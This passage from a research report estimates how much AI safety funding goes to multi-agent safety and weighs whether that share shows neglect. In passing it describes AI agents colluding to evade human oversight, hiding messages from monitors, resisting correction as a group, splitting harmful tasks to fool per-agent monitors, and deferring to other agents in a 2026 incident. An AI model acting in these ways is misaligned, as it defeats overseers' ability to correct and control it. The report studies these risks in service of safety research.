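Whether the rest counts as research depends on what the staff did. Some of them worked on the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, which is as focused on multi-agent safety as any work in the field. They also ran a summer school for 46 people, a retreat for 38 and a contest for language-model agents, and they argued for including multi-agent risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI. All of this work should count toward the field's total funding, but the events and most of the policy work should be excluded when comparing funding with papers.

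Some of the foundation's reported spending did not pay for anything. Its support costs in 2023 included a currency loss of £75,637, and those in 2024 were low partly because of a currency gain of £38,918.

Universities also take overheads from the grants, and these are not shown separately. Schmidt Sciences caps them at 10% of the award in its 2026 call, but many other funders allow more. Removing overheads from only some funders' grants would bias the comparison, so it is simplest to leave them in everywhere and say so.

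### Scaling Trust and the 2026 call

The largest announced sum is for Scaling Trust, a programme of the British research agency ARIA to build secure ways for AI agents to coordinate on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists nearly £50 million (about $63 million) for the programme, roughly twelve times what the Cooperative AI Foundation spent between July 2022 and the end of 2024.

ARIA names seven tooling projects and mentions two theory teams, but gives no amounts for them. Judging by their titles and short descriptions, about three of the nine deal directly with interaction between agents. One is on the security of new multi-agent protocols, one on designing rules of interaction automatically, and one on hiding identifying marks in the movements of robots that work in groups. Others seem to fall outside the narrow definition. One team supplies data on autonomous manufacturing,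 and a theory team is studying models that produce checkable proofs of their own answers, which would be valuable even if there were only one AI system.

If the nine projects were equally large and later ones had the same mix, a third of the programme's money, or $21 million, would go to multi-agent safety. This is a guess, since ARIA has yet to award most of the money. It makes new grants every quarter, and says that some will fill gaps among the existing projects and others will go in new directions.

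The joint call of June 2026 is much easier to code. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) restricts it to risks from large populations of interacting agents that different parties have deployed, so almost any project that fits the call should meet the narrow definition. The call offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones. At those maximums, $10 million could pay for 33 exploratory projects or ten ambitious ones.

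The amount of funding is less certain than its topic. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and $10 million is a ceiling until they publish amounts. Projects last one or two years. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts, with later years depending partly on progress, so a two-year award of $1 million may end up as $500,000 if the second year isn't funded.

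The call could also be counted twice. The announcements give only a single total, not each partner's contribution. Google DeepMind says that the call advances two of Schmidt Sciences' existing programmes as well as Scaling Trust. If ARIA's contribution comes out of its £50 million, adding the two totals counts that part twice. The same applies to any money the Cooperative AI Foundation contributes from its regular budget.

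### The yearly numerator

The final table combines these sources by year of award, in millions of dollars. The last column adds the foundation's staff, events and support costs, and the parts of Scaling Trust that may not be multi-agent work.

| Year | Narrow grants | Broad grants | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2021 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 |
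| 2022 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 2023 | 0–0.4 | 0.8–2.3 | 2.5–3.0 |
| 2024 | 0–0.7 | 0.9–1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 0.1–1.9 | 0.3–2.1 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 2026 | 4–28 | 10–28 | 21–29 |

The 2021 figures include only the Carnegie Mellon and Oxford grants. They are given as a range because the Carnegie Mellon grant may belong entirely in 2021 or mostly in 2023, so the high narrow figures for those two years can't both be right. For 2022, the upper figure for all spending assumes that spending in the first half of the year matched spending in the second.

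None of the three university research grants charged in 2024 is clearly narrow. The upper figure of $0.7 million adds the borderline project on norms, all the fellowships, and the money for MATS and a similar programme.

The low total for 2025 is the sum of the four awards known by name and running costs at the 2024 level. One of the four, a New York University grant, is dated 2024 in the list but is missing from that year's accounts. The high total is what the foundation spent in 2023, which is also roughly one year's payment from its donor. The upper figure for narrow grants is very generous because it counts all the unidentified money as narrow grants.

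The 2026 row relies on the most assumptions. It uses the same range for the foundation as in 2025 and spreads ARIA's £50 million in awards evenly over four years. The low figures include only 40% of the joint call's ceiling, about the share of its planned research funding that the foundation awarded in 2024. The low narrow figure excludes Scaling Trust, and the low broad figure includes a third of it. Both high figures include all of Scaling Trust and the joint call's full $10 million. Any overlap between the programmes would lower the totals, and if the joint awards slip into 2027, the low narrow figure would lose most of its value.

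Even so, the low narrow figure for 2026 is more than five times the high one for 2024.

All the rows are too low because they leave out grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, two philanthropic funds that support AI safety, and from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both gives and receives grants. They also leave out the Foresight Institute's multi-agent programme and Schmidt Sciences' other awards. The gap matters most for 2020, before the Cooperative AI Foundation existed. A blank in that row doesn't mean that nobody paid for multi-agent safety, so it isn't a baseline of zero. Filling the gap would require reading those funders' grant descriptions one at a time, applying the five questions, and removing any money that already appears under another name.

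## Dividing by total AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and published figures for its 2024 spending on AI safety include $12 million and $168 million. The $12 million figure, from the news site Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, counts only technical alignment and oversight projects. The $168 million figure is the funder's own total, from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and covers technical safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field).

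Any multi-agent share is 14 times as large when divided by the lower figure as when divided by the higher one. The higher figure is the better match here because it includes field-building, as do the multi-agent grants, which fund doctoral fellowships and training programmes.

### What philanthropists give

Coefficient Giving's commitments in these areas rose to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures count money promised, some of it over several years. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. The multi-agent grants are also mostly counted by year of award, so the two sets of figures can be compared.

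The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant-seekers and donors, is the most complete source on other funders. It covers only philanthropy, and many of its figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
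| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | about 50 |
| Total | about 555 | about 1,780 |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $49 million higher than the funder's own. The bulletin adds up public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, and those grants probably include some AI policy work that the funder's narrower total leaves out.

The figures in the 2026 column are much less certain. Longview advises wealthy donors, and the total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The bulletin doubles that half-year's growth to get $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants, and the $250 million is a guess at its total by the end of the year. Its programme on AI resilience also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young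 people, so a strict count would exclude part of the money.

Some dollars also appear in two rows because funders give to each other, though the bulletin's compiler doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. Double counting would matter more if someone added the recipients' announcements to the funders' totals. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's supporters, and all three already have rows in the table.

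A reasonable range for philanthropy in 2026 is $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. The low end includes only Coefficient Giving's $1 billion and the $177 million that Longview had added by June. The high end is the bulletin's total.

The estimate of total AI safety funding for 2024 ranges from about $170 million to $290 million. The low end is Coefficient Giving's $168 million plus the Cooperative AI Foundation's own spending. The high end adds $30 million for Longview, which more than doubled its giving in 2025 to over $60 million. It also includes the other funders, assuming they gave as much in 2024 as in 2025.

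### Government money

Governments have spent less on AI safety grants than philanthropists have, at least through programmes labelled as AI safety. The British research agency ARIA announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. That is $75 million at the exchange rate used for the multi-agent grants, $1.27 to the pound. Counting all of it in 2024 would add a quarter or more to that year's philanthropic total, while spreading it over four years would add $19 million a year.

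For 2026, the main additions are one year of ARIA's Scaling Trust, about $16 million, and the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million ($34 million). Another year of Safeguarded AI would bring the government total to about $69 million, roughly 4% of philanthropic giving.

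Even that overstates what governments pay, because OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, and the project's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Some grants could also be counted twice if both the Alignment Project and Canada's AI safety research programme were added in full. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, credits two of its researchers' grants to both programmes.

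The total leaves out grants from public science agencies, which would have to be coded one by one, and the salaries of government staff. For example, the AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, whose salaries are public spending on AI safety but not grants.

It also leaves out the smaller schemes listed in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. One offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for security research. Another supports 20 projects on how AI affects financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Some of these projects might meet the broad definition as work on structural risk.

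### What companies spend on their own research

AI companies rarely publish their safety budgets. The usual way to estimate one is to multiply the number of safety researchers by the full cost of employing each, including computing.

Arb Research estimated in 2025 that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on iterative alignment. If each cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total would be at least $500 million, nearly as much as all the philanthropy in the bulletin for 2025. Excluding ordinary product development could easily make that figure several times smaller.

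If the total includes companies' internal research, the numerator must include it too, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published what its multi-agent research cost. It is better to leave internal research out of both and describe the result as a share of grants.

### Coefficient Giving's 21 research areas

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money, so its priorities largely determine the share that goes to multi-agent safety. It stated them most clearly in *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas, none of which is multi-agent safety.

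Two areas come close to meeting the narrow definition, and both are among the eight that the funder marked as favourites. One is control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AIs could collude to get round human oversight. The other includes messages with a hidden meaning that language models send each other. A project in either area would meet the definition if it studied harm from what the models do together, but a project on a single model that hides its reasoning would not.

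At least one area rules out this kind of work. According to the companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), proposals for alternatives to adversarial training must improve the worst behaviour of a single model, and a system in which other models catch that model's mistakes doesn't qualify.

The omission is weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's views than it may seem. Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank areas by importance. It also expected to fund some proposals outside the 21 areas.

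Counting only specialist funders in the numerator could leave out a significant amount of multi-agent funding. If the $40 million had been divided equally among areas, the two neighbouring areas would have received a total of $3.8 million. If a quarter of that had funded research on collusion or hidden messages between models, that work would have received nearly $1 million, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's narrow grants in 2024.

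General AI safety funds also make grants for multi-agent research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, runs a fund that mostly supports research on other risks, but its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents.

### Grants that cover several topics

Suppose a university centre receives $2 million in general support. It has 40 researchers, and four of them study interaction between AI agents. A coder can count the whole grant as multi-agent safety, none of it, or a proportional part:

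counted amount = grant × (researchers on multi-agent safety ÷ all researchers)

The three rules give $2 million, nothing and $200,000. The choice of rule could decide the result for the whole field, though it makes little difference for one centre. If 50 such centres received a combined $100 million in a year when total funding was $1.2 billion, they would add 8.3 percentage points to the share under the first rule, nothing under the second and 0.8 points under the third.

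The proportional rule is the best default for general support, though it needs staff lists that funders seldom publish. Budgets would be better than staff lists, since one group may use far more computing than another. If a grant is restricted to a particular project, coders should classify it by its purpose, whatever else the recipient does.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* makes a similar compromise in sorting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. It assigns each of 89 organisations one or two cause areas based on its website, and estimates that $34 million went to AI. Two labels are probably enough to separate AI from biosecurity, but they would be too crude for a topic that takes up a tenth of an organisation's time.

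Funders' agendas are a poor substitute for staff lists because the number of headings in an agenda doesn't determine how many good proposals arrive under each. For example, multi-agent risk is one of seven subsections in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, so an equal split would assign it 14% of the money, whatever proposals came in. Once the awards are public, a coder should read them instead of the agenda.

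### The UK's 60 alignment projects

The Alignment Project's wide scope makes it a useful test of the codebook. More than 800 teams applied, and the 60 winners come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One part of the call, the AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, asked for research on incentives that would steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes, so at least a few winners should meet the broad definition.

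The table codes six of the 60. The first three are examples the institute gave. The next two are from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the last is from ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*.

| Project | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Outside | One component checks another, but the aim is a single trustworthy system |
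| Mechanism and information design | Broad | It uses mechanism design, with no stated harm between AI systems |
| Precision optimisation | Outside | It makes the training of a model more predictable |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Outside | It studies how training produces one misaligned system |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Outside, perhaps middle | It concerns human preferences, but the summary mentions no conflict between people |
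| Test awareness | Outside | It concerns models that can tell when they are being tested |

One of the six projects is clearly broad, and none is clearly narrow. The project on preferences would also be clearly broad if its full proposal turned out to be about people who disagree.

The mechanism-design project is the hardest to classify. Its economists want to design "rules of the game" around deployed AI systems, which could include rules against collusion between them. But the institute describes only two strands of work, on how a system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what it should remember or forget, and both questions arise with one AI system and one user.

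One researcher on the test-awareness project leads a group whose interests include cooperative multi-agent systems, so classifying grants by researcher might have put that grant in the multi-agent category.

Six projects are too few to estimate a share, and these six were examples chosen for publicity. Even in a random sample of six, finding no narrow projects would be compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The institute links to its full list of awardees, so the other 54 could also be coded, which would take about two hours if each has a short summary.

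The share of funding would still be uncertain, because the institute gives only a range for its grants, from £50,000 to £1 million. The mechanism-design project is one of the 60 projects, or 1.7%, but it could have received between 0.2% and 3.7% of the £27 million.

Finding a few narrow projects on the list could noticeably change the numerator. Three of them, at the average of £450,000 each, would add $1.7 million. There may not be another such list for a while. The AI Security Institute first announced that another round would open in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

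### The share in 2024 and 2026

The widest range comes from dividing the lowest multi-agent figure by the highest total, and the highest multi-agent figure by the lowest total. For 2024, the multi-agent figure is up to $0.7 million under the narrow definition and $0.9 million to $1.3 million under the broad one.

When the 2026 total contains only philanthropy, the numerator must exclude Scaling Trust because its funder, ARIA, is a government agency. That leaves $4 million to $12 million under either the narrow or the broad definition. With Scaling Trust included, the range is $4 million to $28 million under the narrow definition and $10 million to $28 million under the broad one.

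| Year and definition | Philanthropy alone | With government money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, narrow | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |
| 2024, broad | 0.3–0.8% | 0.2–0.7% |
| 2026, narrow | 0.2–1.0% | 0.2–2.2% |
| 2026, broad | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.2% |

The philanthropic figures for 2026 include the whole $10 million joint call, even whatever ARIA and Google DeepMind contribute, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

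Multi-agent funding grew several-fold between 2024 and 2026, but the narrow ranges for its share of total funding in those two years overlap. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone grew about sixfold, so multi-agent funding had to grow roughly as fast to keep the same share. The share may well have risen, since the upper figure for 2024 is generous, but we can't prove it from these numbers.

The 2026 result also depends heavily on the joint call. Without it, narrow philanthropic grants would total between $0.1 million and $1.9 million, and their share would be at most 0.2%. The 2026 figures would be the same if the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners made the awards in January 2027.

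A large grant can have an even bigger effect. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. If that money had gone to multi-agent safety, the philanthropic share would have been between 9% and 14%. If Resolution spent 5% of the grant on interaction between AI systems, that $8 million would be twice the low estimate for the whole topic.

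The biggest known gap in the numerator is funding from Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation's main donor. The bulletin lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of Macroscopic's three AI safety priorities, alongside misuse and the welfare of AIs, and projects that Macroscopic will give $100 million in 2026. If a third of that went to narrow multi-agent work, the top of the philanthropic range would rise from 1.0% to nearly 4%. The one-third share is a guess based on an equal split among the three priorities, and the $100 million may include other causes, such as animal welfare. Checking Macroscopic's grants would narrow the range more than refining the estimate of total funding.

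No one appears to have published an earlier calculation of this share. The bulletin breaks down money by funder and the Survival and Flourishing Fund analysis breaks it down by cause, but neither separates multi-agent safety from the rest of AI safety.

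## What a small share does and does not show about neglect

Multi-agent safety accounts for about 2% of the safety papers at the big conferences and probably no more than 1% of philanthropic grants. Anyone who calls that neglect needs some idea of what share the topic's importance and tractability would justify.

### The best share under logarithmic returns

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget among several research areas. A convenient assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so going from $1 million to $2 million in an area helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. The value of the whole budget is then

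value = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₙ ln xₙ

where x₁ is the money for the first area and w₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. An area's weight is the part of the benefit from doubling the whole budget that would come from that area.

An extra dollar for an area adds w ÷ x. If a dollar adds more in one area than in another, the funder can do better by moving it, so at the best split w ÷ x is the same everywhere. Funding is then proportional to weight, which means that

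best share of the budget = weight

A share of 2% is therefore right for a funder who gives multi-agent safety 2% of the total weight, too high for one who gives it 1%, and too low for one who gives it 10%. In the last case, the next dollar would do 5.4 times as much good in multi-agent safety as elsewhere. But if the rest of the budget is well divided, spending 2% on multi-agent safety when 10% would be right is only as bad for the field as losing 8% of the total budget.

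The weight depends on how much of the harm from AI comes from interaction and how far research would reduce that harm, neither of which can be found by counting papers or grants. Suppose someone thinks interaction causes a quarter of the harm, and that doubling the research would prevent 4% of it, compared with 10% for other kinds. The weight is (25 × 4) ÷ (25 × 4 + 75 × 10), or about 12%. Someone who agrees about the research but thinks interaction causes only 5% of the harm gets a weight of about 2%, and would find a 2% share about right.

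### Other kinds of returns

The conclusion changes a great deal if returns aren't logarithmic. If returns fall more slowly, so that four times the money doubles the results, the best split favours the areas with the largest weights more strongly. If they fall faster, so that each doubling of the money halves what is left of the problem, the best split is more even.

The table compares multi-agent safety with everything else, treated as a single area. In this table, a weight of 10% means that if both areas had the same funding, the next dollar would do one ninth as much in multi-agent safety as in the other area.

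| Returns | Funding is proportional to | Best share at a weight of 10% | Weight at which 2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall slowly | w² | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| Logarithmic | w | 10% | 2% |
| Fall fast | √w | 25% | 0.04% |

So a person who gives multi-agent safety a tenth of the weight could reasonably think that 2% is too much. The best share in the slow and fast cases also depends on how the other topics are grouped. If the other topics are treated as nine areas, each with the same weight as multi-agent safety, the best share is 10% in every row. With logarithmic returns, the grouping makes no difference.

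The return on each extra dollar may also rise before it falls. A realistic test market where several companies' agents can interact might cost millions to build, and a half-built one wouldn't teach researchers much. In that case, a small, steady share would be the worst choice, and a funder would do better to pay for all of it or none of it.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Readers can compare judgements of neglect with judgements of value when the same person makes both. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, by Critch, gives ten research areas neglect scores out of 10 for 2015 and 2020, and forecasts their scores for 2030. It also scores each area on how much it helps to prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. Critch, who also co-wrote ARCHES, calls the scores entirely subjective.

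| Area | Setting | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AIs | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | Several people | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Several people | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Several of both | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | One AI | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | One AI | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
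| Avoiding side effects | One AI | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agency) | One AI | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness to new conditions | One AI | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | One AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch gave the four areas that involve several people or several AIs an average score of 4.8 for neglect in 2020, and the other six an average of 4.5. For helpfulness, the averages are 5.8 and 3.8. His scores therefore support moving researchers to these four areas mainly because he thinks the work would help more, since the difference in neglect is small. None of the ten areas is multi-agent safety in the narrow sense, so his scores are only indirect evidence about it.

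Critch based many of his forecasts on commercial incentives. He expected interpretability to become less neglected because companies would need to understand their systems to develop them faster. Interpretability now makes up 28% of safety papers at the three big conferences, so he seems to have been right about the direction. He expected work on side effects to stay somewhat neglected because it is easier to punish a harm legally when one party is responsible.

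Critch forecast that MARL would not be neglected at all by 2030. He thought it would keep growing because agents that train against one another provide useful practice for learning algorithms, but he doubted that it would become more civic-minded. Given its helpfulness score of 2, he was in effect forecasting a crowded field that does little for safety. A paper count using the broad definition would show the same growth as a rise in multi-agent work.

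"Neglect" also has two meanings in these scores. For human-robot interaction, Critch gave a second set of scores, each a point lower, for readers who care about an area's absolute size. His main scores were higher because he wanted all of AI research to move in that direction. A count of papers or people can inform the absolute scores, but the main scores depend on how large someone thinks the area should be.

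### A survey of 53 experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a wider group about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert chose categories they knew and, for each area in them, rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

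The six areas on multi-agent interactions ranked 7th, 8th, 11th, 16th, 17th and 18th among the 76 areas with enough ratings. The top two of these six were ways of measuring how agents behave together and multi-agent security. Managing conflicts between values ranked 10th and pluralistic alignment 19th, but the three areas under "cooperative AI and mechanism design" ranked 56th, 57th and 64th. The experts gave high scores to work close to the narrow and middle definitions, and much lower scores to some work that only the broad definition covers.

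These rankings are fragile. Each of the six multi-agent areas had four to seven ratings per question. If one expert had given the 7th-ranked area one point less for importance, it would have dropped to 10th. People also rated their own fields, which may have raised the scores, though the few who rated cooperative AI and mechanism design didn't give their own fields especially high scores.

The promise scores do not work well as weights, because a topic's total depends on how many areas it is divided into. The six multi-agent areas have 10% of all the promise points, which would make a 2% share look far too small. But O'Brien and colleagues divided the field into 76 areas, so any six with average scores would have 8% of the points. If they had divided multi-agent interactions into three areas, the figure would have been about half as large.

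An expert survey published by IAPS recommends multi-agent testbeds as one of several kinds of work that are underfunded relative to the risk, but it didn't ask the experts how much funding each area already had. Its question about an extra $10 million is still useful, because the value of more money depends on what others have already spent. IAPS also made multi-agent systems one of four goals it proposed for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

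### Three grants from 350 applications

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grantmaking in 2024 suggests that multi-agent safety lacked more than money. The foundation received a little over 350 applications for research grants that year and funded three, or less than 1%. It left more than half of its grant budget unspent and ended the year with £2.72 million in reserves, although its policy called for about £150,000.

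The Cooperative AI Foundation found that a large majority of applications were out of scope and that many of the rest didn't match its priorities. It blamed its own description of the field, which it had deliberately kept broad. If 70% were out of scope, about 105 were in scope, and the three grants were 3% of those. For comparison, the AI Security Institute funded 60 of the 800 or more applications to its Alignment Project, or about 7%.

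Good proposals were scarce too. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepted no proposal without conditions or revisions, and several applicants it encouraged to reapply never did. But its process may have made the shortage worse. It asked everyone for a full proposal, gave feedback only with the decision, and had to hire extra reviewers to keep up. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, shortlisted 101 proposals, helped the applicants improve them, and funded more than half.

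The Cooperative AI Foundation moved to a similar two-stage process in 2025. By late July it had made at least four grants, more than in the whole 2024 round, though it had also added a track for smaller early-career projects.

Doctoral students faced a shortage of fellowship places. The Cooperative AI Foundation judged 30% of the 150 applications for its first fellowship relevant and of high quality, which is about 45 people for 16 places, only eight of them fully funded. For 2026, it had 240 applications for 14 places. The foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no longer pays tuition or living costs. Students without another source of income will find it harder to enter the field.

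A field can therefore be neglected even while a funder has money left over. If few established researchers know the subject well enough to write a good proposal, it may be more useful to spend additional money on training people than on another open call. The 2026 joint call will test this on a larger scale, because it offers about twelve times what the foundation awarded in the 2024 round. If the funders award much less than the full $10 million, and don't attribute the shortfall to their own process, money was probably still not the main limit.

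### Why someone might give the area a large weight

Critch argues that technical work has to come before regulation because governments usually demand only what looks technically possible. Companies can call a demand unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years away, but not as easily once researchers have published a method that works. A competition regulator, for example, can't sensibly require a collusion test for purchasing agents until a reliable one exists. On this view, research matters most before the public asks for it, when there are few other reasons to fund it.

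Anderson extends Hammond and colleagues' point about conflict between aligned agents to other safety properties. He cites work showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group, and evidence that monitoring agents one at a time fails when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If such failures are common, some of the progress on single-agent safety won't carry over to groups, and multi-agent safety should get more weight.

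### What businesses will pay for

The funders of the 2026 call expect markets to solve some multi-agent problems and leave others unsolved. This prediction is easier to assess by asking who loses in each case. Panic-buying hurts both biscuit makers, so both should be willing to pay for common protocols and contracts that their agents can rely on. But neither biscuit maker will pay extra for an agent that refuses to collude, because collusion hurts only the mills.

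Critch similarly distinguishes consumer demand from "governance demand", meaning social and political pressure on companies. Protection for the mills has to come from governance demand or from a philanthropist.

In the joint call's research priorities, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists stress-testing the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, which businesses will want anyway. It also lists monitoring whole populations of agents for collective harm, which benefits everyone a little but no single customer very much. The market argument is therefore a good reason to spend less philanthropic money on miscoordination, but a poor one to spend less on collusion.

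### Leaving coordination to aligned AI

Another reply is that single-agent alignment should come first because it would help with everything else. Capable, honest AI advisers could help people draft treaties, design markets and invent ways to verify promises, probably much faster than today's researchers could. Someone who believes this might give multi-agent research low priority now, even if they think interaction between agents is the greatest long-run danger.

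Critch calls it a terrible idea to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who haven't worked on them will be less able to check the answers. He also expects little time to hand these questions over, because he thinks companies will soon sell such systems widely and the world may then become too complicated for people to follow. He concedes that people could agree to slow down, but doubts that current laws and norms are adequate for that.

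His point about checking is only partly convincing. Checking a proof that an auction resists collusion can be much easier than finding one. But a large part of social choice is about whose losses should count, and it is less clear how anyone would check an answer to that.

How much the advisers help also depends on whom they work for. Advisers loyal to the two biscuit makers could help them end a buying panic that hurts both, but would have no reason to protect the mills. Aligned AI is therefore most likely to help with problems that businesses would pay to solve anyway. For the rest, somebody has to want the solution and have the power to impose it. The reply also requires trustworthy advisers to arrive before large numbers of agents with different principals do, and the Cooperative AI Foundation says such multi-agent systems are already beginning to appear.

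### Useful work under other names

A share calculated only from AI safety work may also leave out relevant research in other fields. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats secret collusion between agents as a security problem, along with coordinated attacks in which each agent's actions look innocent on their own. ARIA approaches secure coordination partly through cryptography, and the AI Security Institute is paying economists to work on rules and incentives for AI. Critch places mechanism design and algorithmic game theory within computational social choice, though many people who do that work wouldn't use the label.

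The calculation of the best share can include outside work. Suppose AI safety has a budget of $100 million, and other fields spend $10 million on work that is just as useful for multi-agent safety. Someone with a weight of 10% wants multi-agent safety to have a tenth of the combined $110 million, or $11 million. Other fields already provide $10 million of that, so the safety budget should provide only $1 million, or 1% of its total.

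If only a fifth of the outside work is useful, it counts as $2 million, and the right share of the safety budget is 8.2%. Whether a 2% share shows neglect therefore depends on how much of the outside work is useful. One way to estimate this is to check how often papers that meet the narrow definition use results from economics, security or general game theory, rather than only citing them in the introduction.

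### Research that also speeds up deployment

Some multi-agent research may do harm. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a helpfulness score of only 2 because he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw more promise in teaching separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which might prevent destructive conflicts, but he warned that even this could help machines cooperate at people's expense.

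Some evidence now supports that concern. Anderson reports that OpenAI trained agents to work under another agent's direction, and that it thinks this training was an important reason they deferred to other agents during the 2026 security incident. The training was meant to make teams more useful, but it seems to have also made unwanted coordination easier.

The same objection applies to single-agent alignment. Critch thinks that progress on it brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use. A funder should therefore subtract the expected harm from the value of both kinds of research before comparing them. Some general work on cooperation might then have a weight of zero or less, while tests for collusion keep a high weight. A funder could consistently want more multi-agent safety research under the narrow definition and less under the broad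 one.

### Papers as a measure of effort when AI does the research

A paper used to be a rough sign that somebody had spent months on a problem. When AI does much of the research, the number of papers depends more on how easy a topic is to automate. An AI system can simulate a market a thousand times and write up the result with little human help, but it can't so easily persuade two competing companies to test their agents together.

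Suppose 20 of 1,000 safety papers are about multi-agent safety, and AI then triples the output of papers on that topic while doubling it on all others. The multi-agent share would rise from 2% to about 3% (60 of 2,020 papers), even if no one spent more time or money on the topic.

Spending is a better measure than the number of researchers, because one person may supervise fifty agents and another none. It covers both salaries and computing, though companies publish little about either. The total should include grants of free computing or model access at their market price.

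Money is also a good unit for calculating the best share. If AI makes every dollar in an area three times as productive, logarithmic returns change from w ln x to w ln 3x, which is w ln x plus a constant. The next dollar still adds w ÷ x in value, so the best share of the budget stays the same even if AI speeds up some areas more than others, but the corresponding share of papers changes. Someone who thinks multi-agent safety deserves 10% of the effort should therefore compare that figure with its share of spending, including spending on computing.

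Spending alone doesn't show whether anyone has done the most useful work. A direct check is to list the results a regulator or developer would need and see which ones nobody has produced. For example, Anderson noticed that system cards lack group tests. More papers on simulated markets wouldn't fill that gap unless companies used the methods on their own models before release.
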